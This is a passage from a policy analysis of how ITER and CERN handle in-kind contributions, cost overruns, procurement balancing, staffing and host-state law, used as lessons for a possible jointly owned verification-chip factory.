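To work out the true total cost, seven governments would have to disclose their accounts and agree on exchange rates, a price year and which expenses to count. Fusion for Energy, for example, had spent €905 million on its own administration by the end of 2025, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is part of the cost of a reactor.

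A chip factory whose owners contributed equipment instead of money would have the same problem. Governments that only wanted trustworthy chips might tolerate that, but they would find it hard to tell whether each was contributing its fair share.

### Why the members wanted it this way

Paying in components is more complicated than paying cash, but it teaches each member's industry how to build a fusion reactor. ITER is supposed to lead to a prototype power plant, and the ITER Organization says payment in components prepares every member's industry for that step. Each member gets all of the scientific results, so manufacturing experience is one of the few benefits that a government can lose to another member.

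Spending at home is also easier to defend to taxpayers. By the end of 2025, Fusion for Energy had signed contracts worth €7.16 billion with 694 companies and 75 research organizations. Because the members owe goods, their contributions do not depend on exchange rates, an advantage that Fusion for Energy's *What is the European contribution to ITER?* emphasizes.

The wish to learn probably also explains why several countries make the same kind of part. If one country had made the whole vessel, only that country would have learned how. The members took this furthest with the superconducting cable for the toroidal field coils, the large D-shaped magnets around the vessel. According to the ITER Organization, six Domestic Agencies made the cable and sent it to two of the six to wind into coils. Two finished coils then have to fit together with a vessel sector and a thermal shield, which keeps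 heat away from the cold magnets, to form one module. Wherever two parts meet, their makers have to agree on dimensions, and a change by one can force a change by the other.

One clear advantage of dividing a part among members is having a second supplier. South Korea could take over two European vessel sectors because it was already making two of its own, and the director of Fusion for Energy has said Europe built on the lessons of the Korean work. If only one member makes a part, the project depends on that member, as it did on Russia for a large ring magnet that arrived after the invasion of Ukraine.

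### The estimates fail

Soon after the project started in 2007, the 2001 estimate proved far too low. The members have since replaced the plan three times. Europe's costs are the best documented, so the table uses those.

| Plan | Planned start of operation | Europe's estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 design, the basis for the treaty | 2018 | €2.7 billion |
| 2010 plan | 2020 | €6.6 billion up to 2020 |
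| 2016 plan | December 2025 | €6.6 billion up to 2020, then about €7 billion up to 2035 |
| 2024 plan | 2034 | €25.8 billion |

The rows are not fully comparable. The first three costs are in 2008 prices, and the last probably is not. The €2.7 billion excludes Fusion for Energy's running costs, which the later figures include. The first three dates are for "first plasma", an early test of an incomplete machine, whereas 2034 is the date for starting research with more of the equipment installed. Even so, Europe's estimate more than doubled between the first plan and the second.

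By 2012 the project was behind the 2010 schedule and over budget again. The European Commission later explained that the members had based the 2010 plan on an immature design, so the ITER Organization kept changing the design. Each change gave the Domestic Agencies a new specification for parts they had already designed or ordered. The agencies paid for the changes from their own budgets, so the organization, which had made most of them, did not bear the cost directly.

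The reactor building was affected most. Europe was supplying it in kind, and its walls and floors had to fit the equipment that other members were designing for it. Changes to a component often required changes to the building. New safety requirements after the Fukushima accident of 2011 added to the work. In December 2015 Fusion for Energy estimated the overruns on Europe's components at more than €2 billion.

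The members' agencies scheduled their work differently. European and American schedulers assumed that the work would go well, then made a separate allowance for likely delays. The Asian agencies mostly left that allowance out. As a result, the dates in the seven schedules that the organization combined were not comparable.

### The 2013 assessment and the reforms

In 2013 an independent assessor of ITER's management blamed poor leadership at the top of the ITER Organization and recommended replacing the director-general early. The assessor also called for simpler decision-making, a stronger project culture and more awareness of nuclear safety. In November 2014 the Council chose a new director-general, who took office in March 2015. All seven governments, including the United States, China and Russia, had to agree to the change, and did so within about a year of the assessor's report.

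The new director-general took charge of all technical decisions, including those that affected the Domestic Agencies. An executive board and joint teams brought the organization and the agencies together on the most difficult parts, such as the vessel and the buildings. The reform also cut the number of deputy directors-general from seven, one for each member, to two. The European Commission called this an important step towards removing politics from the organization.

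The reform most relevant to payment in kind was the Reserve Fund. When a design change by the ITER Organization makes a component more expensive, the fund compensates the Domestic Agency. The members pay into the fund in cash according to their construction shares. If design changes had caused half of the €20.8 million overrun in the earlier example, the fund would have covered €10.4 million. The member would have paid about €0.9 million of that through its share of the fund, and the other €10.4 million alone.

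The fund gives the organization a reason to avoid changes, because they now cost it money. But it has not fully compensated the Domestic Agencies. Europe expected to recover about €200 million (in 2008 prices) by 2025 for the design changes known by 2016, about a tenth of the overruns Fusion for Energy had reported.

The organization also began to freeze the buildings' design floor by floor. After a floor's deadline, only the director-general could approve a change. Fusion for Energy needed reform as well. It had had five directors in nine years, and a 2009 assessment had found that it lacked industrial expertise. The director who took over in 2016 was the first its board had chosen with a focus on experience of industry and large projects.

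Better management did not immediately produce a reliable schedule. In November 2015 the organization proposed to move first plasma from 2020 to 2025 and to double its staff. The Council rejected the proposal and sent it to outside reviewers, who reported in April 2016 that the new schedule made no allowance for anything going wrong. The reviewers warned that the estimates were not yet reliable because "some risks will inevitably materialize", according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*.

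Later in 2016 the Council nevertheless approved a plan with first plasma in December 2025, the earliest technically possible date. The organization postponed parts it did not need for the first test, which also spread the cost over more years. In January 2017 the US Department of Energy rightly concluded that the schedule needed more slack, but its estimate of another 24 months was far too low.

### The defects of 2022

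The French nuclear regulator halted ITER's assembly in 2022, and late that year ITER disclosed defects in two of its main components. The edges of the first vacuum vessel sectors were misshapen, so the welding machines could not join them as planned. The thermal shields' cooling pipes had cracked where chemical residue from manufacturing had corroded the metal. In 2023 crews lifted the one module they had installed back out of the pit.

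South Korea had made all of the vessel sectors on site at that point, because Europe began delivering its own only in late 2024. The first Korean sector had arrived in 2020. If the Korean arrangement had the same two-year limit on repairs as the American one, the limit had expired or nearly expired for that sector by the time ITER announced the problem. A short warranty does not suit a project whose parts wait for years before they are joined.

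Pietro Barabaschi became director-general in late 2022 and promised the members a realistic plan. He presented it to the Council in June 2024, according to Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024). The ITER Organization's stated reasons for the plan are assembly delays, the work of demonstrating the reactor's safety and repairs to critical components. At the same meeting, the Council reviewed the repairs to the vessel sectors and thermal shields, according to the trade site Inspenet.

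In October 2025, the European Court of Auditors gave a cost estimate for the new plan that was €4.2 billion higher than the previous one, and it doubted whether the EU could finance its commitments. Much of the increase presumably comes from the longer schedule, since the project has to pay its staff and contractors for more years.

### Progress since 2024

In November 2025 the ITER Council noted that the project was somewhat ahead of its new schedule and had spent less than planned in 2024 and 2025, according to the ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025). World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that crews installed the sixth of the nine vessel modules in July 2026, almost six months early. By the end of 2025 they had also stacked five of the six modules of the central magnet, which the United States supplies.

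The schedule has just moved back by nine years, which makes it easier to be ahead of it. Still, progress on the modules matters more than progress elsewhere, because they are the hardest part of the assembly and determine when everything else can happen.

The large components have arrived, but the members still owe others. Europe, for example, began full production of its 215 panels for the vessel's inner wall only in 2025.

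### How much of the delay comes from payment in kind

The European Commission attributes the delays before 2017 to the novelty of the machine, the immature design, slow management and poor coordination between the ITER Organization and the Domestic Agencies, but it does not estimate how much delay each caused. The Commission is not neutral, because it represents Europe on the Council and was asking for more money at the time. Its paper criticizes Fusion for Energy but puts most of the blame on the ITER Organization.

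Some of these causes had nothing to do with paying in components. Nobody had built a tokamak of this size, and an unfinished design leads to expensive changes however the members pay. The pandemic and the new safety rules after Fukushima would also have affected a project funded in cash.

The poor coordination, on the other hand, was largely a result of members paying in components. A single buyer would have had to pay for its own design changes, and would probably have made fewer. ITER did not create a fund to imitate this arrangement until 2015.

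Late deliveries also caused serious delays of their own. The 2016 plan called for first plasma in December 2025, but Europe's last vessel sector arrived about ten months after that date, and crews still had to install and weld it. Europe might have hurried more if the defects of 2022 had not delayed everything else. But Europe was already so late in 2016 that the Council gave two of its sectors to South Korea. That transfer required a Council decision and Europe's consent, whereas a buyer paying cash could have moved the work to another company as soon as the first one struggled.

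It is harder to tell whether payment in components caused the defects, since ITER could have bought the same faulty parts from the same factories with cash. But ITER may find it harder to reject a component from a member government, which votes on its budget and can veto its choice of director-general, than from a contractor.

Some evidence suggests that payment in kind can work. Europe and Japan built a smaller tokamak in Japan, JT-60SA, from parts that both supplied. In 2017 the European Commission described it as on time and on budget, but an electrical fault later delayed it, and it first made plasma in 2023. It also had only two partners, compared with ITER's seven. ITER itself is now ahead of its plan, although its members still pay in components. Its progress improved after one person gained authority over the whole design, the design settled down and most of the parts arrived.

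The machine's novelty and unfinished design probably caused most of the early delay, while payment in kind made each problem slower and more expensive to fix. Working chip factories already exist, so the founders of a joint one could finish its design before dividing up the equipment. ITER's members divided up the work first and didn't put one person in charge of the design until 2015.

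## How contracts and jobs are divided among the members

CERN's members pay in cash, so the laboratory has to choose whose firms get its orders, and it uses a formula to steer contracts towards countries that have received too few. ITER's members settled most of this in 2006, when they agreed which of them would supply which components. Both organizations also have to decide whose citizens to hire, and the ITER treaty has one loosely worded sentence on sharing out jobs. At both sites the host's side still gets more than its share.

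### Who pays for CERN

CERN's 25 member states owe it 1,232 million Swiss francs for 2026. According to CERN, Germany pays the most, at 20.4 percent or 252 million francs, followed by the United Kingdom (15.1 percent), France (13.0 percent) and Italy (9.6 percent). Those four pay 58 percent of the total. Estonia pays the least, about 2 million francs, and has one vote, as Germany does.

CERN's member states contribute according to national income. For 2011, CERN averaged each state's net national income over three years and converted the result into Swiss francs, according to its *Scale of Contributions of the Member States for 2011*. A state with a tenth of the members' combined income would therefore pay a tenth of their contributions. The Council adopted revised arrangements in December 2025, but the largest economies still pay the most. ITER doesn't base construction contributions on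 national income, and South Korea pays the same one-eleventh as the United States.

Associate members add another 43 million francs in 2026, including 19 million from India and 2 million from Pakistan. Including other income, CERN received 1,438 million francs in 2025 and spent 1,398 million, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Full members left only 0.1 percent of their 2025 contributions unpaid, while associates left half of theirs unpaid, according to the report's appendices.

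### Who may bid, and how CERN keeps score

CERN spent 633 million Swiss francs on purchases in 2025, according to its *Annual Procurement Report 2025*. Only firms from member and associate states can normally compete for the part that the members fund, and even they cannot bid unless CERN invites them.

For a large order, CERN surveys the market and then chooses which firms to invite to tender. According to CERN's *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025), it considers each firm's technical and financial strength, any past dealings with the firm, and the country it would supply from. The number of firms CERN invites from each country depends partly on what that country pays and how much business it has already received, so CERN starts balancing contracts among countries before any firm has named a price.

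CERN normally buys supplies from the lowest bidder that meets the specification. To see whether the orders are fairly spread, it calculates an industrial return coefficient for each state:

**Return coefficient = the state's share of CERN's purchases ÷ the state's share of contributions to the budget**

CERN calculates a coefficient for each member state by dividing its firms' share of supplies by the state's share of the budget, both measured over the previous four calendar years. If a state pays 5 percent of the budget and its firms make 4 percent of the supplies, its coefficient is 0.8. CERN calls a state "well balanced" at 1.0 or above and "poorly balanced" below that. The calculation leaves out utilities, orders under 2,000 francs, purchases from non-member states and anything paid for with outside money.

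Long-term services on the site, such as cleaning and maintenance, have a separate coefficient with a target of only 0.4. Local firms have an advantage in this work. Hartley notes in *Considerations on Holistic View of Return* that they dominate civil engineering, on-site services and utilities at CERN.

For supplies, the goods' country of origin matters, not the location of the bidder's head office. The country of origin is where a firm makes the goods or carries out the last major step in making them.

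The table lists each state's share of 2026 contributions, its coefficients for 2019 to 2022 from Unnervik (2023), and its current classification for supplies, taken from CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*.

| State | Share of 2026 contributions | Supplies, 2019–2022 | On-site services, 2019–2022 | Status for supplies, March 2026 to February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.4% | 0.91 | 0.12 | Poorly balanced |
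| United Kingdom | 15.1% | 0.41 | 0.44 | Poorly balanced |
| France | 13.0% | 1.25 | 2.52 | Well balanced |
| Italy | 9.6% | 1.31 | 0.21 | Well balanced |
| Spain | 7.0% | 0.71 | 1.33 | Well balanced |
| Netherlands | 5.1% | 0.78 | 0.02 | Poorly balanced |
| Switzerland | 3.8% | 5.06 | 9.89 | Well balanced |

The two largest payers, Germany and the United Kingdom, are both poorly balanced. Switzerland, one of the two hosts, is far ahead of every other member. If the contribution shares were about the same then as now, Swiss firms supplied roughly as much as German firms, although Germany paid more than five times as much as Switzerland.

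The states cannot all have coefficients above 1. Purchase shares and contribution shares each add up to 100 percent, so the coefficients, weighted by contribution, must average about 1. Switzerland's 5.06 means that its firms made about 19 percent of the supplies. The other states, which pay 96 percent of the budget, shared the remaining 81 percent of the orders and so averaged 0.84. At CERN the shortfall is spread over many countries, most of them on good terms. If a factory had two equal owners, any contract that raised one owner's coefficient above 1 would push the other's below it.

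### One tender, step by step

Suppose that in late 2026 CERN wants power supplies for its magnets and expects to pay about 2 million francs. Any purchase of 400,000 francs or more needs a market survey and an invitation to tender, which take nine months on average. At 1.5 million francs or more, the Finance Committee, where the member states are represented, must also approve the contract. Five firms bid, all technically and financially sound. This example uses real thresholds and classifications with invented bids.

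| Origin of the goods | Bid (million francs) | Above the lowest bid | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2.00 | – | Well balanced |
| Spain | 2.10 | 5% | Well balanced |
| Germany | 2.30 | 15% | Poorly balanced |
| Netherlands | 2.36 | 18% | Poorly balanced |
| United Kingdom | 2.50 | 25% | Poorly balanced |

The lowest bid comes from France, which is not a poorly balanced state, so CERN looks for bids from poorly balanced states that are no more than 20 percent above it, or up to 2.40 million francs. The German and Dutch bids qualify, but the British bid does not. If the lowest bid had come from a poorly balanced state, it would have won at once.

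CERN then negotiates with both firms. The German firm wins the contract if it agrees to match the French price of 2.00 million, which means cutting its own price by 13 percent while still meeting the full specification. If it refuses and the Dutch firm agrees, the Dutch firm wins. If both refuse, the French firm gets the order. The Spanish firm made the second-lowest bid but doesn't get a chance to match the French price.

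CERN pays 2.00 million francs in every case, so the advantage for poorly balanced states costs it nothing on this contract. The French firm bears the cost, since it may lose the contract despite making the best bid. Over the years, that may discourage firms in well balanced states from bidding, or from bidding low.

A state's classification can change from year to year. Spain was classified as poorly balanced until the end of February 2026. A year earlier, the Spanish firm would have had the first chance to match the French price, and would have needed to cut its own by only 5 percent.

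Several other rules could change the result:

- A bid counts as coming from poorly balanced states only if at least 60 percent of its value originates there. If the German firm bought half the value of its power supplies from Italy, it would lose its advantage.
- CERN can split the order. It could divide this one between the German and Dutch firms and leave the French firm out completely. They would have to bring their prices as close to 2.00 million as CERN found acceptable, so a split can cost more than a single award.
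- CERN usually ranks bids before transport costs, which helps firms far from Geneva. It switches to delivered prices if the bid that is cheapest before transport would cost over 10 percent more than the cheapest delivered bid.
- If a bid looks abnormally low, the firm must explain it. CERN rejects the bid if the explanation does not hold up.

Price matching works only when price decides the award. CERN can also award contracts for best value, scoring quality as well as cost, and bidders then get no chance to match prices. Since June 2024 it has not needed the Finance Committee's advance permission to award contracts this way. The buyers of equipment for a verification-chip factory would care a great deal about quality and security, so price matching would probably be of little use to them.

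### Has the balancing worked?

CERN has a stronger tool, limited tendering, which excludes the better-placed countries from the start. Before June 2024 it could use this only to favour states with a coefficient below 0.4. Now it can restrict a tender to goods and services from the 12 states with the lowest coefficients, as Hartley explains in *Streamlined procurement now helps us all*. The current 12 include the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Sweden and Israel, but not Germany.

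Under the old version, once a state rose above 0.4, CERN could no longer favour it in this way, and it might fall back below that level. Lara (2024), in *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules*, called this the "yo-yo effect". Lara, who headed CERN's procurement service, also warned that having fewer bidders could raise prices. CERN had used limited tendering in only 11 of 259 price enquiries and invitations to tender in 2023.

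Small states' returns would fluctuate widely under almost any rule. In 2023 CERN bought 269 million francs' worth of supplies. At that level of spending, Estonia's 2026 share of contributions would correspond to about 450,000 francs a year, or 1.8 million over four years. A single contract for 2 million francs would therefore make Estonia well balanced for four years, but its return could drop to zero when that contract left the calculation.

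The worst imbalances have become less common. Nine states had a coefficient below 0.4 for supplies in 2021, five in 2023 and only two, Norway and Israel, in 2025. But the number of balanced states fell from 11 in 2019 to seven in 2021 and had recovered only to ten by 2025. The 2024 reform came too late to explain the fall from nine states below 0.4 to five, and limited tendering was too rare in 2023 to have contributed much that year. CERN's efforts to find new suppliers may have helped, and so may luck with a few contracts.

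The reform made buying faster. CERN's purchasing thresholds dated from 1965, and Swiss prices have risen fivefold since then. Doubling most of the thresholds let CERN handle 65 purchases in 2025 as price enquiries, which typically take three months instead of nine.

Cash also makes it easier to replace a supplier in trouble. In 2025 a firm that assembled complex circuits for CMS, one of the collider's two largest detectors, stopped work. CERN went directly to the firm's circuit-board subcontractor and found other companies to do the assembly. Losing the firm still slowed work on the detector, but CERN replaced it without a vote of member governments, which ITER needed to move two vessel sectors from Europe to South Korea.

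### When outsiders pay

Different rules apply to money from outside the members' contributions. For example, if an American agency funds part of a detector through one of CERN's recognized experiments, CERN may approach firms that manufacture in the United States, even though the country is not a member, and the price-matching rule does not apply. American firms can therefore win orders paid for with American money, but the United States gains no claim on the rest of CERN's budget.

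The detectors also need chips. The new inner tracker for ATLAS, the other large detector, uses radiation-resistant chips from commercial foundries, which make chips to customers' designs. The experiments pay for most such purchases. CERN says it is watching the political situation around TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, because the company is important to production. Return coefficients can only move orders between the members' firms, so they don't help when no member has a suitable foundry.

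### What ITER buys with cash

The ITER Organization also signs its own contracts, mainly for assembly and services. In March 2024 Lara put the organization's average spending on purchases at about 350 million a year, compared with 500 million for CERN, treating a euro and a Swiss franc as equal.

ITER gives its managers more freedom with this money. They need committee approval only for competitive contracts of at least 2.5 million, or 5 million for construction. CERN's limit was 750,000 francs at the time and is now 1.5 million francs. For a contract with a single chosen supplier, the limit is 1 million at ITER and 200,000 francs at CERN. Both now ask for three bids on contracts of 10,000 or more.

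ITER has less reason than CERN to balance its cash contracts by country, since its members already place most of the work at home. That could change as the project moves from making parts to assembling them. Assembly has to happen in Provence, and nearby firms will probably benefit, as firms around Geneva do from CERN.

### Jobs at ITER

Under Article 7 of the treaty, as published by the European Commission, the organization must appoint staff on their qualifications, but it must also consider whether there is "an adequate distribution of posts among the Members", given what each contributes.

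The article puts qualifications first, entitles no member to a set number of posts, and sets no penalty for missing the target, so the target is not a quota. The staff figures for the end of 2025 confirm that ITER does not treat it as one. The table compares each member's share of the 1,092 staff with its share of construction costs.

| Member | Share of construction cost | Share of staff | Staff above or below a proportional share |
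|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 45.5% | 62.6% | +188 |
| Russia | 9.1% | 9.4% | +4 |
| China | 9.1% | 9.2% | +1 |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 6.7% | −26 |
| Japan | 9.1% | 5.3% | −41 |
| United States | 9.1% | 3.8% | −57 |
| India | 9.1% | 1.7% | −80 |

These gaps will look worse once ITER is operating, because the cost shares will change. The United States will then pay 13 percent, which would correspond to 142 of today's posts, but it now holds only 42.

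Europe has a surplus because the site is in France, where a European engineer can take a job without moving a family to another continent. India's shortfall arises partly because the table leaves out the project associates, most of whom are Indian. With them included, India provides about 13 percent of the combined total, more than its share of the cost.

China has its full share of staff, while Japan has little more than half of its own, despite Euratom's promise on Japanese staff in 2005. Distance cannot explain this difference. Pay may be part of the reason, since a salary that attracts an engineer from one country may not attract one from another. Governments can also make a difference by encouraging people to apply, and China and Russia may have tried harder to do so. The ITER Organization notes that members may recommend staff.

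A chip factory could have the same difficulty. If the United States and China each relied on having its own engineers on the production line, a promise of "adequate distribution" would be too weak. Each would need a guaranteed number of places in particular jobs, and would have to be able to fill them.

### Loans, short contracts and the top posts

ITER employs some of its staff directly, and its members second, or lend, the rest as part of their contributions in kind. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning the conclusion, by the Commission* (2006) describes draft staff rules under which ITER would employ about half of its staff directly. Jobs for which French regulations favoured continuity would go to direct employees.

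Each appointment lasts up to five years, and the 2006 drafts made direct employees' contracts renewable. Short terms help members build up their own fusion programmes, because staff can bring home experience of the machine. They also make many employees think about their next job, which may well be at an institute their own government funds. Seconded staff have an even closer tie to home if they expect to return to the employer that lent them.

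The director-general also serves five years, and the Council can extend the term once, by up to five more. Pietro Barabaschi took office in late 2022, so a full first term would end in late 2027. Any of the seven members, including Russia, could block an extension.

The Council appoints the other senior staff on the director-general's proposal and needs only a weighted vote to do so. The director-general appoints everyone else. This gives the director-general a good deal of protection from governments that want a particular person in a particular post. Even so, each member had its own deputy director-general until the reforms of 2015, an arrangement much closer to a quota than anything in the treaty.

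### Who works at CERN

CERN had the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff on its own budget in 2025, and 35 percent of its staff were on limited-duration contracts. It also had 1,235 fellows and graduates, mostly early in their careers. The largest group was its 12,639 users, the visiting scientists who work on the experiments. Users belong to universities and institutes elsewhere, so CERN does not have to find posts for them or divide those posts among its members.

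A country can therefore have a large presence at CERN without many employees, or even a vote. The table shows where the users' home institutes were at the end of 2024, according to CERN (2025).

| Location of home institute | Users |
|---|---|
| All member states | 7,704 |
| Italy | 1,657 |
| Germany | 1,260 |
| United Kingdom | 1,029 |
| France | 856 |
| All associate members | 602 |
| India | 158 |
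| Pakistan | 35 |
| Observers: United States | 2,101 |
| Observers: Japan | 229 |
| States with cooperation agreements | 1,770 |

American institutes sent about 17 percent of all users, more than the institutes of any member state. These figures count users by institute rather than citizenship, so a Chinese physicist at a German university counts under Germany. CERN (2024) reported 110 nationalities in its wider community.

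CERN tries to recruit more widely for its own posts without reserving places. In 2025 it aimed to have people from underrepresented countries make up 25 percent of the candidates on its interview lists. More than 21,000 people applied for staff jobs that year, and CERN interviewed 720 and hired 218. The share of new staff who came from member states it classes as poorly balanced (here presumably in staffing) rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 38 percent in 2025. The share of graduate offers made to people from such countries rose from 27 to 34 percent.

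A target for interviews is a sensible compromise, because it widens the choice of candidates without forcing a manager to hire a weaker one. It would not be enough for rival states that each needed their own people working at the factory.

### Loyalty and vetting

Article 7 of the ITER Agreement makes the staff's responsibilities "exclusively international in character". Neither the director-general nor the staff, including seconded staff, may seek or receive instructions from any government, and the members promise not to try to influence them. CERN's Convention has a very similar rule for its director-general and staff. ITER staff must still follow French law on matters such as nuclear safety and site security.

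The organization's legal immunities are also meant to prevent any one member from gaining undue influence. But Article 7 provides no way to detect a breach of the ban and no specific penalty for one. If a government phoned one of its citizens at ITER to ask for a favour, the other members would probably never know. The public rules therefore don't show how well the ban works.

Article 7 has no provision for security clearances, or for members to object to one another's candidates for ordinary posts. The French rules on site security could involve checks on people who enter, but those checks would be meant to protect a nuclear installation and would not necessarily reassure one member about another's engineers.

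CERN and ITER can hire staff from all their members with little risk because those staff have few secrets to betray. CERN shares its results openly, and ITER's members all have a right to the science. In a verification-chip factory, a single engineer secretly working for one government could help add a hidden circuit, and the chips might be worthless to the other side if it found out. The owners would need to agree on background checks and on who could work alone, and the staffing rules in the CERN and ITER treaties offer no model for that.

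The members would also have to consider workers whom the organization does not employ. Only about a sixth of the people at ITER's site are on its staff. CERN had about 2,000 contractors' employees in 2024, in addition to its staff and users. The treaty rules on posts and government instructions apply to staff, so they do not cover an electrician or cleaner from a local firm, even if that person works beside the machines.

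## What the host state gives and what it controls

The host side supplies ITER's land, roads and power connection, and France exempts the ITER Organization from most taxes and lawsuits. But the organization has to obey French law on safety and security, and people who work at the site for local firms have to obey French law in general. France also kept the right to license and inspect the reactor, and in January 2022 its nuclear regulator refused to let ITER start joining the core together. The refusal still stood in April 2026. CERN's site straddles the border between its two host states.

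### Land, roads and power

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) includes the treaty's Annex on Site Support. Under the annex, the host must provide the following at its own expense:

- land for all of ITER's buildings and any extensions
- roads and bridges from the port of Marseille that can take the largest and heaviest components
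- transport of the members' components from the port, or from Marignane airport, to the site
- a power connection that can deliver up to 500 megawatts in pulses and 120 megawatts continuously
- enough cooling water to carry away an average of 450 megawatts of heat
- an international school for the children of staff

The reactor will draw its heaviest loads in bursts, so the annex has one figure for pulsed power and a lower one for continuous supply. Maintenance on the connection must not interrupt the continuous supply. The host also has to offer many smaller services, including buses, a cafeteria, gardening and the disposal of radioactive waste. It can charge for some of these, but only at cost.

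In 2025 a 330-tonne chamber for testing magnets at low temperature arrived from China. At 22 metres long and almost 11 metres wide, it was the longest load ever to travel the route, according to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d’information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026). It crossed a lagoon near Marseille by water and then spent five nights on the road. Without the annex, China would have had to negotiate the journey with French authorities or pay for it.

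As the Host Party, Euratom must provide all this support, but in practice France provides much of it. In November 2006, the European Commission designated the French atomic energy commission to act for Euratom, and that body set up an agency to do this, according to the ITER Organization. If the agency failed to deliver, Euratom would still be responsible to the other members. But the annex sets no penalty for such a failure, so the members would have to rely on the treaty's weak dispute procedure.

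### What France agreed not to do

France is not a party to the treaty, so it signed a separate headquarters agreement with the ITER Organization in November 2007. The agreement took effect in April 2008, and its full text is in *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008*, published in the Journal officiel de la République française.

The agreement makes ITER's buildings, archives and documents inviolable, so French officials normally need the director-general's consent to enter. France cannot requisition or confiscate the organization's property or censor its official communications. Except in a few cases, such as road accidents, French courts have no jurisdiction over the organization unless it waives its immunity.

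ITER pays no direct taxes, and France waives or refunds the tax on purchases that ITER strictly needs for its official work. Staff pay French income tax on their pensions but not on their salaries. The organization can import and export goods free of duty. It is also exempt from import and export bans, except those under safety and security law or the treaty's rules on peaceful use and non-proliferation. To sell or give away duty-free goods, it must first get France's agreement or pay the duty.

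People at ITER have very different levels of protection, depending on their position:

| Group | Immunity from arrest | Immunity for official acts | Entry and residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' representatives on the Council | Yes | Yes | Exempt from immigration restrictions |
| Director-general and principal deputy | Yes, as heads of diplomatic missions | Yes | As heads of diplomatic missions |
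| Other staff | No | Yes | No work or residence permit, if they hold a special French card |
| Visiting researchers | No | No | Same permit exemption as staff |
| Contractors' employees | No | No | Ordinary French rules |

The last group is the largest. A member that sent its engineers through a contractor would get them almost none of this protection.

Staff and their families also have a right to the same help that diplomats get in returning home during an international crisis. That right could matter a great deal to Chinese or American engineers at a joint chip factory.

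The immunities are meant to protect the organization's work, and the Council must waive them when they would obstruct justice and a waiver would not harm ITER. A waiver needs a unanimous vote, so if French prosecutors wanted to try an engineer over a contract signed for the organization, the engineer's own government could prevent the trial.

If France and the ITER Organization cannot settle a dispute over the headquarters agreement by negotiation, either can take it to arbitration without the other's consent. ITER's members have no such right in disputes with one another. A chip factory's owners would probably want that right in both kinds of dispute, since a host could otherwise break its promises and block any ruling on them.

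### Where French law still applies

Article 14 of the ITER Agreement requires the ITER Organization to observe French law on public and occupational health and safety, nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, nuclear substances, the environment and "protection from acts of malevolence", such as sabotage. Article 12 adds that immunity does not reduce this duty. The organization describes the arrangement as unique among treaties of this kind. The organization is therefore a "nuclear operator" under French law, and in November 2012 a French decree authorized it to create the installation.

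ITER's site is inviolable, but the French nuclear regulator must inspect it. Under the headquarters agreement, French authorities and the director-general agree on a programme of inspections, some of them unannounced, and the director-general counts as having consented to every inspection in it. The agreement set a range of five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year, which France could propose to revise after the first year. If inspectors find something wrong, they can come more often and keep their access until both sides agree that ITER has fixed it. The regulator carried out five inspections in 2024 and five in 2025.

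France can also impose its own remedies if it believes that ITER is breaking the rules. It first notifies the organization of the corrections it wants. If they reach no solution by a set deadline, France can impose protective measures and, in an emergency, order the facility to suspend operation. It can skip the notice when a risk is serious and imminent. France doesn't need a vote of the ITER Council for any of this, although Council decisions on the same subjects require Euratom's consent.

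One ITER clause settles who pays if the cost of dismantling the reactor rises before France takes over the site and the decommissioning fund. ITER pays for increases caused by changes to its design or schedule. France pays for increases caused by changes to its own rules on decommissioning or waste, unless those changes follow international standards. The clause covers only that fund, so the members bear the cost when French safety rules make construction more expensive. Still, a similar rule would discourage a chip factory's host from inventing new requirements.

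### The regulator's refusal in 2022

In 2013 the French nuclear regulator, then called ASN, set "hold points" for ITER, where the organization had to prove that the work so far was safe before continuing. The third covered assembling the reactor inside its cryostat, the vacuum chamber around the whole machine. ITER asked for permission on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to examine the file.

A week before the deadline, ASN refused the request to start assembling the tokamak equipment inside the cryostat. Its president's letter of 25 January 2022, *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat*, gave reasons that mostly concerned radiation, weight and welds.

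Fusion releases neutrons, which make the surrounding materials radioactive. ITER expected the reactor to produce more neutrons over its life than the maximum in the plant's design basis. ASN, the French nuclear safety regulator, found that ITER's maps of radiation levels did not properly account for the materials' growing radioactivity, and that ITER had not yet realistically estimated the doses workers would receive in rooms next to the nuclear buildings. ITER had also reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material an accident could release.

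More shielding would reduce the doses, but shielding is heavy, and ITER had not finished designing it. In 2014 ASN had let ITER pour the part of the slab that has to carry everything, but had asked it to prove, before installing the equipment, that the slab could bear the load. As of 2022, ITER's model of the building left out recent design changes, the most severe earthquake it had to consider, and existing damage, including places where the slab had separated from its earthquake bearings.

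ASN was also not satisfied that ITER's planned methods for welding and checking the joints would work on the first two sectors of the vacuum vessel, whose edges were misshapen.

ASN told ITER not to do anything to the misshapen sectors that would be hard to undo. It recommended a thorough review of the whole design, preferably with outside experts. ITER could then submit a new file with a final design and complete evidence.

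The organization's public account was much milder. Perrier (2022), who headed ITER's safety and quality department, wrote in *Tokamak assembly hold point* that the regulator had "requested some further clarifications" as a normal part of licensing. Perrier expected to supply the main answers by the middle of the year and reported no effect on the schedule. *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* (Physics Today, 2022) described the same letter as an order to halt assembly. That description was more accurate, because ASN had asked for a finished design and a new application.

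However, Perrier explained that the hold point only stopped ITER from welding the first two sectors together, the step it regarded as irreversible. ITER could still put modules in the pit, and it lowered the first one in May 2022. Later that year, inspectors found "a lack of safety culture" in how ITER was dealing with some manufacturing defects, according to ASN.

ASN's refusal therefore probably delayed ITER little at first. In February 2022 the second module was still months from completion, so crews could hardly have started welding before the cracks in the thermal shields' cooling pipes forced them to stop anyway. If they had started, the pipes would have been much harder to reach, so ASN's advice to avoid irreversible steps turned out to be good.

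### Repairs, but still no permission to weld

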